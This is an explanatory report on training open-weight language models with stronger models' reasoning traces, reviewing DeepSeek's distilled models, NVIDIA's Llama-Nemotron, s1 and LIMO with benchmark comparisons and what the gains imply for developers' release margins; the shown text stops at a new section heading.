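# Adding reasoning to released language models by training them on stronger models' reasoning traces

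## How a published model learns to reason from another model's traces

In September 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba published Qwen2.5, a family of language models that anyone can download. The instruction-following version with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solved about 27% of the problems in a selective American mathematics contest for school students. Four months later another Chinese company, DeepSeek, published a retrained version of the same 32-billion-parameter network, which solved about 73%. DeepSeek kept the network's size and design but trained it further on some 800,000 examples, about three quarters of them long worked reasoning by a stronger DeepSeek model. This kind of training is called trace distillation.

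Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's model themselves in *s1* and got 26.7%, or 8 of 30 problems, but they took the retrained version's score of 72.6%, or about 22 problems, from DeepSeek's report. Differences in test settings may explain part of the gap of about 14 problems, but probably not all of it.

### Open weights, base models and instruct models

Qwen2.5 is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run and retrain it. A company that only rents out access to a model over the internet can withdraw the model, monitor how customers use it, or refuse to let them retrain it. It gives up all of these controls when it publishes the weights. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1* that further fine-tuning could compromise the safety protections of a public model such as theirs.

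Developers build such models in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. DeepSeek's V3 model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been tuned to follow instructions. An instruct model is a base model that its developer has tuned to do so, and developers often publish both. Alibaba's instruct model and DeepSeek's retrained version both come from the same base model.

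In trace distillation, the model that writes the reasoning is called the teacher, and the model trained on that reasoning is called the student. Others can train the student without its original developer's involvement or knowledge.

### What a reasoning trace contains

A reasoning trace is the long step-by-step text, with checks and changes of approach, that a model writes before its answer. Guo and colleagues print one in full from their training data. The problem involves a sum of $n$ square roots whose $k$-th term is $\sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$, where the positive numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ add up to 17. $S_n$ is the smallest possible value of the sum, and the task is to find the one $n$ for which $S_n$ is a whole number.

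The trace starts by treating each term as the hypotenuse of a right triangle. This approach makes only partial progress, so the trace switches to calculus, which gives $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$. The next line is "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps", followed by a numbered review of the derivation. The trace then factors 289 to find $n = 12$ and confirms it by computing $\sqrt{21025} = 145$. The final answer comes after all this, as a tidy, textbook-style solution that omits the rechecking.

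The student is meant to learn from that leftover material. Guo and colleagues argue that human-written solutions make poor training targets for reasoning because they often omit reflection and verification. The chatty first-person style, by contrast, is partly a product decision. DeepSeek had annotators rewrite early traces in a conversational style that users find more engaging, and it warns against taking that style as a sign of human-like intelligence.

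### The procedure

The process begins with collecting questions, usually exam and contest problems that have known answers. Muennighoff and colleagues gathered 59,029 of them from 16 sources, more than half from a single collection of online mathematics problems. They then removed questions that shared a run of eight consecutive words or tokens with the tests they planned to use. Otherwise, the student model could score well by recalling problems from its training.

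The person building the dataset sends each question to the teacher and stores the trace and answer it returns. They can run the teacher on their own machines or use a model that a company rents out, provided the company lets customers see the reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues did the latter, using Google's Gemini Flash Thinking.

Developers then filter the traces, most often for correctness. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the teacher's code against test cases. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each question and kept only the correct ones. It also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. Muennighoff and colleagues filtered for difficulty and variety and kept wrong answers, because they thought the student should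 learn the process of reasoning more than the solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists open projects whose final training sets range from 800 examples to more than a million.

The student then trains on the surviving examples by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which a model learns to predict example texts token by token. The texts are long, with DeepSeek's mathematics examples averaging about 6,100 tokens and its programming examples about 7,400.

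The finished student responds to a new question by writing its own reasoning trace, then a marker that closes the reasoning, then the answer. Every answer therefore takes more computation, and a tester who caps the output at a few hundred tokens will cut the student off before it answers. Users can control the length of the reasoning with budget forcing, a technique from *s1* that inserts the closing marker to end the reasoning early, or suppresses the marker and appends the word "Wait" to prolong it.

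### The training loss

Write $x$ for the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the teacher's trace and answer. Training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to the next token of the teacher's text, given the question and everything before that token. The question's own tokens do not count towards the sum. Nothing in the formula is special to reasoning: Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, uses a sum of the same form to train a model to write one document given a related one.

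In a toy example that shows where the learning happens, the teacher is asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry" and outputs only three tokens: a hasty "2", then "Wait", then the correct "3". The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity training changes only the probability of "Wait".

| Teacher's token | Student's probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
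|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Wait | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Total | | 5.52 | | 1.83 |

Before training, the student would have produced this sequence with probability 0.50 × 0.01 × 0.80, or 0.4%. After training, the probability is 16%. Most of the loss came from "Wait", because the student almost never began a recheck, though it could already count to 3 once one had begun. Training also raises a token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability, so the push is much stronger for "Wait" (0.99) than for "3" (0.20).

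The loss counts the hasty guess of "2" exactly as it counts the correct "3", because it measures only how closely the model imitates the trace. Correctness affects training only if the builders filter the traces for it.

### How this differs from matching probabilities and from reinforcement learning

"Distillation" first became common in machine learning as the term for a closer kind of copying, in which the student learns to match the teacher's full output probabilities. Where the teacher wrote "Wait", it may have given that token a probability of 0.6 and "So" a probability of 0.3. The student would train on both numbers, along with those for every other token in the vocabulary. Training aims to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's distribution, $q$.

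Trace distillation trains the student on the teacher's text alone, while probability matching uses the teacher's full next-token probabilities. The two methods are closely related, because the SFT loss, averaged over many unfiltered traces from the teacher, equals the divergence that probability matching minimizes, plus a constant. A single trace gives a noisy sample of the information that the full probabilities would give exactly. Trace distillation is easier to use because companies that sell access to their models seldom reveal full probabilities, and the simplest versions of probability matching also need the teacher and student to share a vocabulary.

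Reinforcement learning (RL), in the sense that matters here, is training that rewards a model's own attempts when a checker finds the answer correct. It needs no teacher. DeepSeek's algorithm draws a group of attempts at one question, gives each a reward $r_i$, and computes an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the rewards provide no training signal. SFT on a teacher's trace provides a target for every token, even on problems the student has never solved.

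RL also requires far more sampling. With RL alone, Guo and colleagues raised a 671-billion-parameter base model's score on the contest mentioned above from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run had 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. During training, the traces grew longer and the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. Trace distillation lets others reuse the results of such a run without repeating it. The two methods can also be combined, and Hariri and colleagues describe SFT on traces followed by RL as a common recipe among open-weight reasoning models.

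### Whether the ability was already there

Researchers disagree about how much the student learns. Yang, who co-led the work on *s1*, argues that the ability to reason must already be in the pretrained weights, because the student improved greatly after training on only a thousand examples, roughly half of them with wrong answers, compared with trillions of tokens in pretraining. On this view, fine-tuning only brings out, as an explicit trace, an ability the model gained in pretraining. DeepSeek's account of its own base model fits this argument, since the pretraining text contained a good deal of mathematics and code and, according to the company, a significant volume of reasoning.

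But fine-tuning may do more than switch on a format. The 32-billion-parameter student trained on a thousand examples scored 50% on the contest before any budget forcing, well below the version DeepSeek trained on 800 times as many. If fine-tuning only switched on a format, the extra examples should have added little. However, the two students had different teachers, which could also explain some of the gap, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a thousand examples could ever match the larger set.

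This dispute affects how much a developer can learn from testing a model before publishing it. If the reasoning ability is latent, a small in-house distillation can expose much of it. If the traces teach the model something new, a stronger teacher next year could add more than any test today would reveal.

### The tests

Four tests recur in this literature.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 problems across the year's two papers. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so guessing is nearly useless and marking is automatic. High scorers go on to the national olympiad. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, which makes the score a coarse measure.
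- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, which OpenAI selected from a larger benchmark.
- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at doctoral level. Experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7%.
- LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems together with their dates, so that testers can choose problems newer than a model's training data. A program passes if it gives the right output on test cases. The DeepSeek-R1 evaluation used problems from August 2024 to January 2025.

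Muennighoff and colleagues report that, before reasoning training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 84.0% on MATH-500, 49.0% on GPQA Diamond, and 26.7% on AIME 2024. No method could have added more than 16 points on MATH-500. AIME 2024 left far more room for improvement, which is one reason the most striking gains appear there. The AIME 2024 problems were also public before Qwen2.5 came out, unlike the 2025 problems used in later tests.

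Most scores are pass@1, the chance that one attempt is correct. Some testers estimate it from a single run in which the model always picks its likeliest next token, as Muennighoff and colleagues usually did. Others draw several attempts per problem at random and average the results, which reduces the noise. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

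$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

so a model with a 30% chance per attempt has about a 94% chance of at least one success in eight. A training method can therefore raise pass@1 a good deal merely by making rare successes common.

### Before January 2025

Researchers first got language models to reason step by step through prompting, around 2022, by showing them a few worked examples or adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Training on such reasoning soon followed. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a model write rationales, kept those that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the same model on them and repeated the cycle. In *Distilling Step-by-Step* (2023), Hsieh, Li and colleagues used rationales from a 540-billion-parameter Google model to train models with under a billion parameters. The same year, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft trained *Orca*,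 a 13-billion-parameter model, on explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-4.

All of this was trace distillation or close to it, but the rationales were mostly short and direct, and they seldom included the backtracking common in modern traces. That changed with o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. OpenAI had used large-scale RL to train the model to reason at length before answering, and accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning and did not publish its method. Other groups tried to reproduce the result, some with elaborate search procedures and multiple cooperating models.

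In November 2024 Alibaba published the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that wrote out its reasoning in full. In December Google released an experimental Gemini model that also showed its reasoning. By January 2025 the NovaSky group had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on roughly 17,000 examples from QwQ. DeepSeek released R1 the same month, with open weights and visible reasoning.

### Release margins

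When developers test a model before publishing it, they measure what it can do with its training so far. The release margin is the gap they keep between this measured capability and a level judged dangerous, to allow for later improvement by others.

Trace distillation is one such improvement, and it is cheap, so the evidence on it bears directly on how wide the margin should be. That evidence needs to show how large the gains are on science and dangerous tasks as well as contest mathematics, whether they hold up when other people run the tests on new problems, and whether a developer with Qwen2.5 ready to publish in September 2024 could have predicted the 73% result.

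## DeepSeek's distilled models and other developers' own measurements

The model that scored 73% was one of six, four Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models, that DeepSeek trained in the same way on the same traces. DeepSeek published the results alongside R1 in January 2025. Because the training was the same, the differences between the six models' scores come mainly from the models DeepSeek started with.

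### The training data

*DeepSeek-R1* lists the number and average length of the examples in each domain. Multiplying the two gives the share of tokens in the last column.

| Domain | Examples | Share of examples | Average tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 7,436 | 36% |
| STEM (science questions) | 10,124 | 1.3% | 4,929 | 1.2% |
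| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3% | 2,739 | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 100% | 5,355 | 100% |

Mathematics and code make up 92% of the tokens, and science makes up hardly any. The whole set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, compared with trillions for pretraining.

DeepSeek sampled the reasoning examples from an intermediate version of R1 that had completed only the first of R1's two rounds of RL, not from the finished model. This intermediate version appears to be the one DeepSeek calls Dev2, which scored 74.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for the finished R1.

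DeepSeek checked some answers with a program and others by giving its V3 model the reference answer and asking it to judge the response, so a few wrong answers may remain in the dataset. The mathematics problems came only from competitions held before 2023, which should keep AIME 2024 out of the fine-tuning data. DeepSeek estimates that creating the dataset took 5,000 GPU hours, or about $10,000 at rental prices. This excludes the much larger cost of training the teacher.

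### The six students and their scores

DeepSeek trained each student with SFT alone, for two to three epochs (complete passes through the data). It left out RL to show what distillation could do by itself, and said that adding RL could substantially raise the scores below.

| Student | Starting model | Starting model's release | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
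|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | September 2024 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | September 2024 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | September 2024 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
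| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | December 2024 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |

The scores are pass@1 percentages, except in the last column, which gives Codeforces ratings. Codeforces is a programming-contest site that rates competitors much as chess federations do. DeepSeek ran each model on ten past contests and calculated the rating it would have earned. A rating of about 1,690 is higher than the ratings of roughly 90% of human participants.

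DeepSeek released its student model based on Llama 3.1 six months after Llama 3.1 came out, and the one based on Llama 3.3 about six weeks after Llama 3.3. Within the Qwen family, larger student models did better on every test, although going from 14 to 32 billion parameters added only 3 points on AIME. Llama-70B scored slightly lower on AIME than Qwen-32B, despite having more than twice as many parameters.

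The distilled Qwen-32B did about as well on contest math and programming as the intermediate model that apparently wrote its traces, which is about twenty times its size. It scored 72.6% on AIME to the larger model's 74.0%, and its Codeforces rating was 1691 to the larger model's 1687. It was well behind on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, at 62.1% to 70.7%.

Users can raise the students' accuracy by sampling several answers to each problem and taking the most common one. When DeepSeek did this with 64 answers per AIME problem, Qwen-7B's score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, matching Qwen-32B's score with the same method. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning training, improved only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

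### Before and after

DeepSeek's table compares the distilled models with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The distilled Qwen-1.5B beat both on AIME, but that result doesn't show how much the training added. Measuring that requires comparing each distilled model with the same model without that training.

Other groups published suitable scores for three of the six. Muennighoff and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and NVIDIA's report on its own reasoning models, *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), has scores for the two Llama instruct models. In the table below, the figure in brackets is the net reduction in errors as a share of the earlier errors.

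| Model family | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.7 → 72.6 (63%) | 84.0 → 94.3 (64%) | 49.0 → 62.1 (26%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8 → 70.0 (60%) | 73.8 → 94.5 (79%) | 50.5 → 65.2 (30%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 → 50.4 (45%) | 50.4 → 89.1 (78%) | 25.3 → 49.0 (32%) |

All three students gained 40 to 46 points on AIME. Qwen gained only 10 points on MATH-500, but the share of errors removed was almost the same. The students improved less in science, eliminating less than a third of their errors on GPQA Diamond even though all three had plenty of room to improve.

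One likely reason is that science made up only about 1% of the training data. Another is that GPQA questions require specialist facts, and a model that never learned a fact in pretraining cannot recover it by rechecking its work. Even so, a gain of 13 to 24 points on doctoral-level science is large. GPQA questions have four options each, so the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored at chance before this training.

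### Problems with the comparison

DeepSeek started from a base model in five of the six cases, while the "before" scores come from instruct models. DeepSeek's 178,000 general examples taught some of what Alibaba's and Meta's own tuning had taught, so the comparison measures the difference between two kinds of tuning. Only Llama-70B started from the same instruct model used for its "before" scores. Its gains are about the same size as Qwen-32B's, which suggests that the mismatch matters little.

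The instruct model is arguably the right baseline for a developer deciding whether to publish. The developer would normally test that model for dangerous capabilities, and would want to know how capable a model someone else could build from the base model published with it.

The two smallest Qwen students started from models that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, so their AIME scores are higher than an ordinary model of the same size would reach by training on the same traces. Qwen-7B beat Llama-8B by 5 points on AIME, yet the two were level on GPQA Diamond.

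Test settings also differed. DeepSeek averaged the scores of 64 randomly sampled responses to each AIME and GPQA question, each up to 32,768 tokens long, while Muennighoff and colleagues usually took one response, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. DeepSeek avoided that method after finding that it makes reasoning models repeat themselves and their scores vary widely between versions. An instruct model with short answers is probably affected less, so the direction of any bias is unclear. With only 30 problems, the sampling error on a score of 26.7% is up to 8 points, far too small to explain a 46-point gap.

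A better check uses problems that did not exist when the models were trained. In NVIDIA's table, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct scored 25.8% on AIME 2024 but 6.7% on AIME 2025, possibly because some of the 2024 problems were in its training data. DeepSeek's Llama-70B scored 55.0% on the 2025 problems. Both models scored lower than they had on the 2024 problems, but the gap between them was slightly larger, at 48 points.

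### Distillation against reinforcement learning on the same base

DeepSeek also ran an experiment that avoids most of these problems. It trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model with RL instead of traces, using mathematics, code and science questions, for more than 10,000 steps, about as many as in its RL run on the 671-billion-parameter model.

| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
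|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Trace distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

RL brought the model roughly level with Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. Distillation beat it on every test, by 26 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench.

DeepSeek concluded that distilling a stronger model into a smaller one works very well, while small models trained with RL alone need enormous computing power and may still perform worse. It added that although distillation is economical, going beyond what existing models can do may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

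The experiment supports the first conclusion for someone who already has the traces. It leaves out what it took to train the teacher, which DeepSeek trained with RL, the same method it was comparing with distillation. The experiment also used only one RL run, and better runs were possible. NVIDIA's table lists 79.5% on AIME 2024 for Alibaba's later QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that gained much of its ability from RL.

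Evidence on RL with still smaller models is mixed. In DeepSeek's early trials, RL on a 7-billion-parameter and a 16-billion-parameter model produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. But after a later RL run, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruct version. DeepSeek chose that model, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI announced o1, to rule out o1-style reasoning text in the pretraining data as the cause of the gain. The score is still far below what distillation achieved with a newer model of the same size.

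The 32-billion-parameter run also suggests how much a developer could have foreseen in September 2024. DeepSeek's student scored 46 points higher on AIME than Alibaba's instruct model. RL alone, without a teacher, gained about 20 of those points, and Alibaba could in principle have discovered that gain before release by running a similar, though expensive, experiment. The other 26 points came with traces from a model that did not exist at that time.

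### A stronger teacher: DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B

In May 2025 DeepSeek updated R1. The new version, R1-0528, scored 91.4% on AIME 2024, up from 79.8% for the original. This time DeepSeek used the reasoning traces to train only one model, the base version of Qwen3 8B, a newer Alibaba model.

A university AI toolbox's *DeepSeek-R1* page sets the student's scores beside those of Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B:

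| Test | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek's student |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.3 | 76.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.0 | 61.1 |

The 10-point gain on AIME is measured against Qwen3-8B, which already has a thinking mode, whereas the earlier gains of 40 points or more were measured against models without one. The table therefore compares two reasoning models made from the same base. Training on DeepSeek's traces produced better results in contest mathematics than Alibaba's own training, but did not produce better results in science.

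The absolute scores changed more than the differences. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student scored 50.4% on AIME 2024 in January, and another student of that size scored 86.0% four months later. Both the teacher and the starting model had improved, and DeepSeek did not retrain the old Llama model on the new traces, so nobody can tell from these figures how much each contributed. A developer who published weights in 2024 would most want to know the teacher's contribution, because those weights are fixed while teachers keep improving.

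### More traces for the same models: Llama-Nemotron

NVIDIA came closer to that test because it started from Llama models that DeepSeek had already used. Of the three models in its Nemotron family, Nano (8 billion parameters) comes from Llama 3.1 8B, Super (49 billion) from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and Ultra (253 billion) from Llama 3.1 405B Instruct.

R1 was the main teacher. *Llama-Nemotron* reports about 3.9 million reasoning examples in the training data, including 2.2 million in mathematics, 1 million in code and 709,000 in science. For mathematics, NVIDIA sampled 16 responses to each problem and discarded those that did not reach the expected answer. Where it had no reliable answer, it treated the most common answer among the responses as correct.

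NVIDIA published scores both after SFT and after all later training, which makes it possible to see what each stage added.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Nano after SFT | Nano, final | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Super after SFT | Super, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 25.8 | 63.3 | 67.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 51.6 | 47.1 | 6.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| MATH-500 | 50.4 | 94.4 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 93.2 | 96.6 |
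| GPQA Diamond | 25.3 | 53.5 | 54.1 | 50.5 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| IFEval | 81.8 | 69.9 | 79.3 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 89.2 |

The AIME 2025 scores for the two 8-billion-parameter models cover only the first 15 of the 30 problems. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as to use a required format.

SFT accounts for practically all of Nano's improvement in reasoning. NVIDIA later trained Nano on preferences between pairs of responses, mainly to repair the drop in instruction-following, and the reasoning scores changed little.

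For Super, SFT supplied 80% to 90% of the gain on each of the four reasoning tests. The rest came from short rounds of RL that rewarded instruction-following and helpfulness. NVIDIA did not aim this RL at mathematics or science, and speculates that the training helped the model use knowledge it already had.

Super's figures don't isolate the effect of the traces, because NVIDIA also cut the network from 70 to 49 billion parameters and retrained it on 40 billion tokens to repair the damage. The company shrank Ultra too, then trained it on 153 billion more tokens before it saw any reasoning examples in SFT. At that point Ultra scored 80.4% on MATH-500, compared with 69.6% for the original Llama. Comparing the original Llama with the finished Ultra would wrongly credit those 11 points to the traces.

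Ultra is the only one of the three that NVIDIA trained by RL specifically for reasoning. According to NVIDIA, SFT brought Ultra close to R1, and RL then took it past R1 on GPQA Diamond, using about 140,000 GPU hours. The company argues that distillation inherently limits a student to its teacher's level. That plausibly describes these runs, but it would not reassure a developer for long, since others can switch to a better teacher or add RL as NVIDIA did.

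### How much the result depends on who does the training

The most useful comparison in these results is between Nano and DeepSeek's Llama-8B. Both use Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 network, and both learned from R1 or an earlier version of it. After SFT, Nano scored 12 points higher than DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024, 5 points higher on MATH-500 and 4.5 points higher on GPQA Diamond. The old Llama weights could therefore learn more than they had in DeepSeek's release, even from much the same teacher.

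NVIDIA attributes much of Nano's performance to the mix of data. In early experiments the model did badly on chemistry, a large part of GPQA, so NVIDIA increased the share of chemistry examples and the score rose. Performance on code kept improving, without levelling off, as NVIDIA increased the number of examples from 25,000 to 736,000. Additional science examples seem to have helped less. NVIDIA used 70 times as many as DeepSeek for those 4.5 extra points, which fits the idea that missing knowledge limits small models on GPQA.

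The larger models show the opposite result. Super and DeepSeek's Llama-70B both began as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, but after SFT Super scored 7 points lower on AIME 2024 and 17 points lower on LiveCodeBench (40.9% against 57.5%). Its smaller network may explain part of this. NVIDIA also says that it used an early version of its code data, and that it trained for only one epoch because it was short of time and computing power, although smaller runs had suggested that three or four epochs at a higher learning rate would work better.

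So a well-equipped company with millions of traces can get much worse results than another team gets from the same published model. A developer who runs one trial distillation before release should expect someone else to get better results.

### One set of weights, two very different scores

NVIDIA trained its models to reason only when asked. An instruction at the start of the conversation turns "detailed thinking" on or off, and the training data included short answers for the "off" setting. After SFT, the same Nano weights scored 62.5% on AIME 2024 with thinking on and 3.3% with it off. The scores were 94.4% and 38.0% on MATH-500, and 53.5% and 33.3% on GPQA Diamond.

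Without its long traces, Nano was worse at mathematics than the Llama model it came from. Most of what distillation added appears only when the model writes out its reasoning. This is some evidence that SFT teaches a way of working more than new facts, though NVIDIA had trained the model to answer briefly in the "off" setting, which may have lowered those scores further. A tester who leaves out one line of instructions could therefore conclude that a retrained model is no more capable than the original.

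### What developers' own scores leave open

DeepSeek and NVIDIA worked separately on models from two families, and both found gains of tens of points in contest mathematics and smaller but substantial gains in science. This pattern is unlikely to be an accident of test settings, though the exact figures are less certain.

NVIDIA used scores on some of the same reasoning tests to choose which version of each model to keep, which favours lucky results. DeepSeek screened its own training data for text that overlapped with the tests, but it admits that this method misses paraphrased questions. It also had no control over what Alibaba and Meta used in pretraining.

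Reported scores for one model can differ, even when they come from the same company. DeepSeek's paper gives R1 a score of 75% on AIME 2025, while its later model card gives 70%. The paper's figure covers only 15 problems, which may fully explain the difference. DeepSeek reported 76.3% on AIME 2025 for its Qwen3 student, but the evaluation company Artificial Analysis measured 63.7%, according to Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B*.

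Hariri and colleagues argue that a score depends on the whole test setup, including the prompt, sampling method and token limit, as well as on the model. They add that recent open-weight models often differ in their training and in several of these conditions at once. Comparing two finished models therefore gives little evidence of why one is better. The contribution of the traces also becomes harder to isolate as developers combine SFT, RL and switchable reasoning.

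Developers also have little reason to release a distilled model that performs poorly, so the published cases probably overstate what an average attempt achieves. This matters less for release decisions, because one successful attempt is enough to put the improved model into circulation. The choice of tests matters more, because DeepSeek reported its distilled models' results only on mathematics, science and programming, and those scores do not measure whether the same training made the models better at anything dangerous.

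## Experiments with about a thousand traces: s1 and LIMO

In early 2025 two academic groups achieved much of DeepSeek's improvement in contest mathematics using far fewer examples than DeepSeek's 800,000. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1-32B on 1,000 examples, and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 800. Both groups started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

### How s1 chose its thousand questions

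The original pool of 59,029 questions included old AIME problems, crossword puzzles, 182 probability problems from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams and 23 brain-teasers like those trading firms ask in job interviews. After collecting a Gemini trace for every question, Muennighoff and colleagues cut the pool in stages.

They dropped questions on which Google's service had returned errors, which left 54,116, and then questions with formatting faults such as references to missing images, which left 51,581. To remove easy questions, they had two models attempt each one: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model they would later train. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the attempts, and they discarded every question that either model answered correctly, which left 24,496.

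Claude also sorted the questions by field, such as geometry or quantum theory. A program picked a field at random, drew one question from it, and repeated this until the set had 1,000 questions from 50 fields. It favoured questions with long traces, on the assumption that harder problems need more reasoning. The question with the longest trace in the chosen field had about a one-in-two chance of being drawn, and the next longest about one in four.

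However, Muennighoff and colleagues chose 384 of the thousand without this draw, taking them directly from sources they already trusted: AIME and GPQA questions that Gemini had answered correctly, and problems from the MATH collection with correct answers and especially long traces. The three tests they used to judge the model come from the same sources. More than a third of the training set therefore resembles the tests, though this is not leakage, because they kept the test questions out of the training data.

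Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded only 53.6% of the thousand traces as correct, partly because the selection favoured hard questions. Experiments in *Style over Substance* (2025) support the decision to keep the incorrect traces for their reasoning, since even traces written to reach wrong conclusions substantially improved the student.

### What training added, and what longer reasoning added

Training took 26 minutes on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours. That would cost about $14 at the $2 per GPU-hour implied by DeepSeek's estimate of its own costs. Training covered each example five times, in 315 steps.

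The traces had to be complete. When Muennighoff and colleagues cut the training texts off at 4,096 tokens, which shortened 74% of them, the student scored 30% on AIME 2024 instead of 50%. It also wrote about three times as much per problem, because most of its training texts ended before the answer.

The table separates the effect of training from the effect of budget forcing, which changes only how long the finished model reasons.

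| Test | Before training | After training | With budget forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 56.6 | 59.6 |

Training accounts for most of the improvement. On AIME, training raised the number of solved problems from 8 to 15, and budget forcing added two more. On GPQA Diamond, training added 15 correct answers and budget forcing added six.

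Muennighoff and colleagues illustrate budget forcing by asking a model how many r's are in "raspberry". The model spells out the word but skips one of the two r's near the end, counts two, and is about to end its reasoning. The software blocks the end-of-reasoning marker and appends "Wait". The model then rereads the question, spells the word in full and counts three. Its final answer attributes the first count to a quick reading.

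Part of the benefit comes from cutting reasoning short. With a cap of around 30,000 tokens and no added "Wait", the model scored 93.0% on MATH-500 and 57.6% on GPQA Diamond. The cap helped because it forced the model to give its best guess when its reasoning had fallen into an endless loop. The cap accounts for the whole MATH-500 gain and a third of the GPQA gain.

The last column also appears to combine the best setting for each test. Appending "Wait" four times gave 56.7% on AIME, 92.2% on MATH-500 and 58.6% on GPQA Diamond. Appending it twice gave higher scores on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond but only 53.3% on AIME. The choice of word made little measurable difference. "Hmm" and "Alternatively" each gave 50.0% on AIME, one problem fewer than appending "Wait" twice.

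The AIME gain levelled off at six uses. With more, the model tends to repeat itself and eventually reaches the limit on how much text it can process at once. Hariri and colleagues point to a more general weakness. Budget forcing uses all the extra computation to extend one line of reasoning, so the model can correct an early mistake only later in the same trace.

Longer traces are not better in themselves. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried resampling answers until one was under a set length, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suggest that the model writes short traces when it is on the right track from the start and long ones when it has to backtrack. Telling the model how many tokens to use did not work well either, because it could not count them reliably.

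### Comparison with voting

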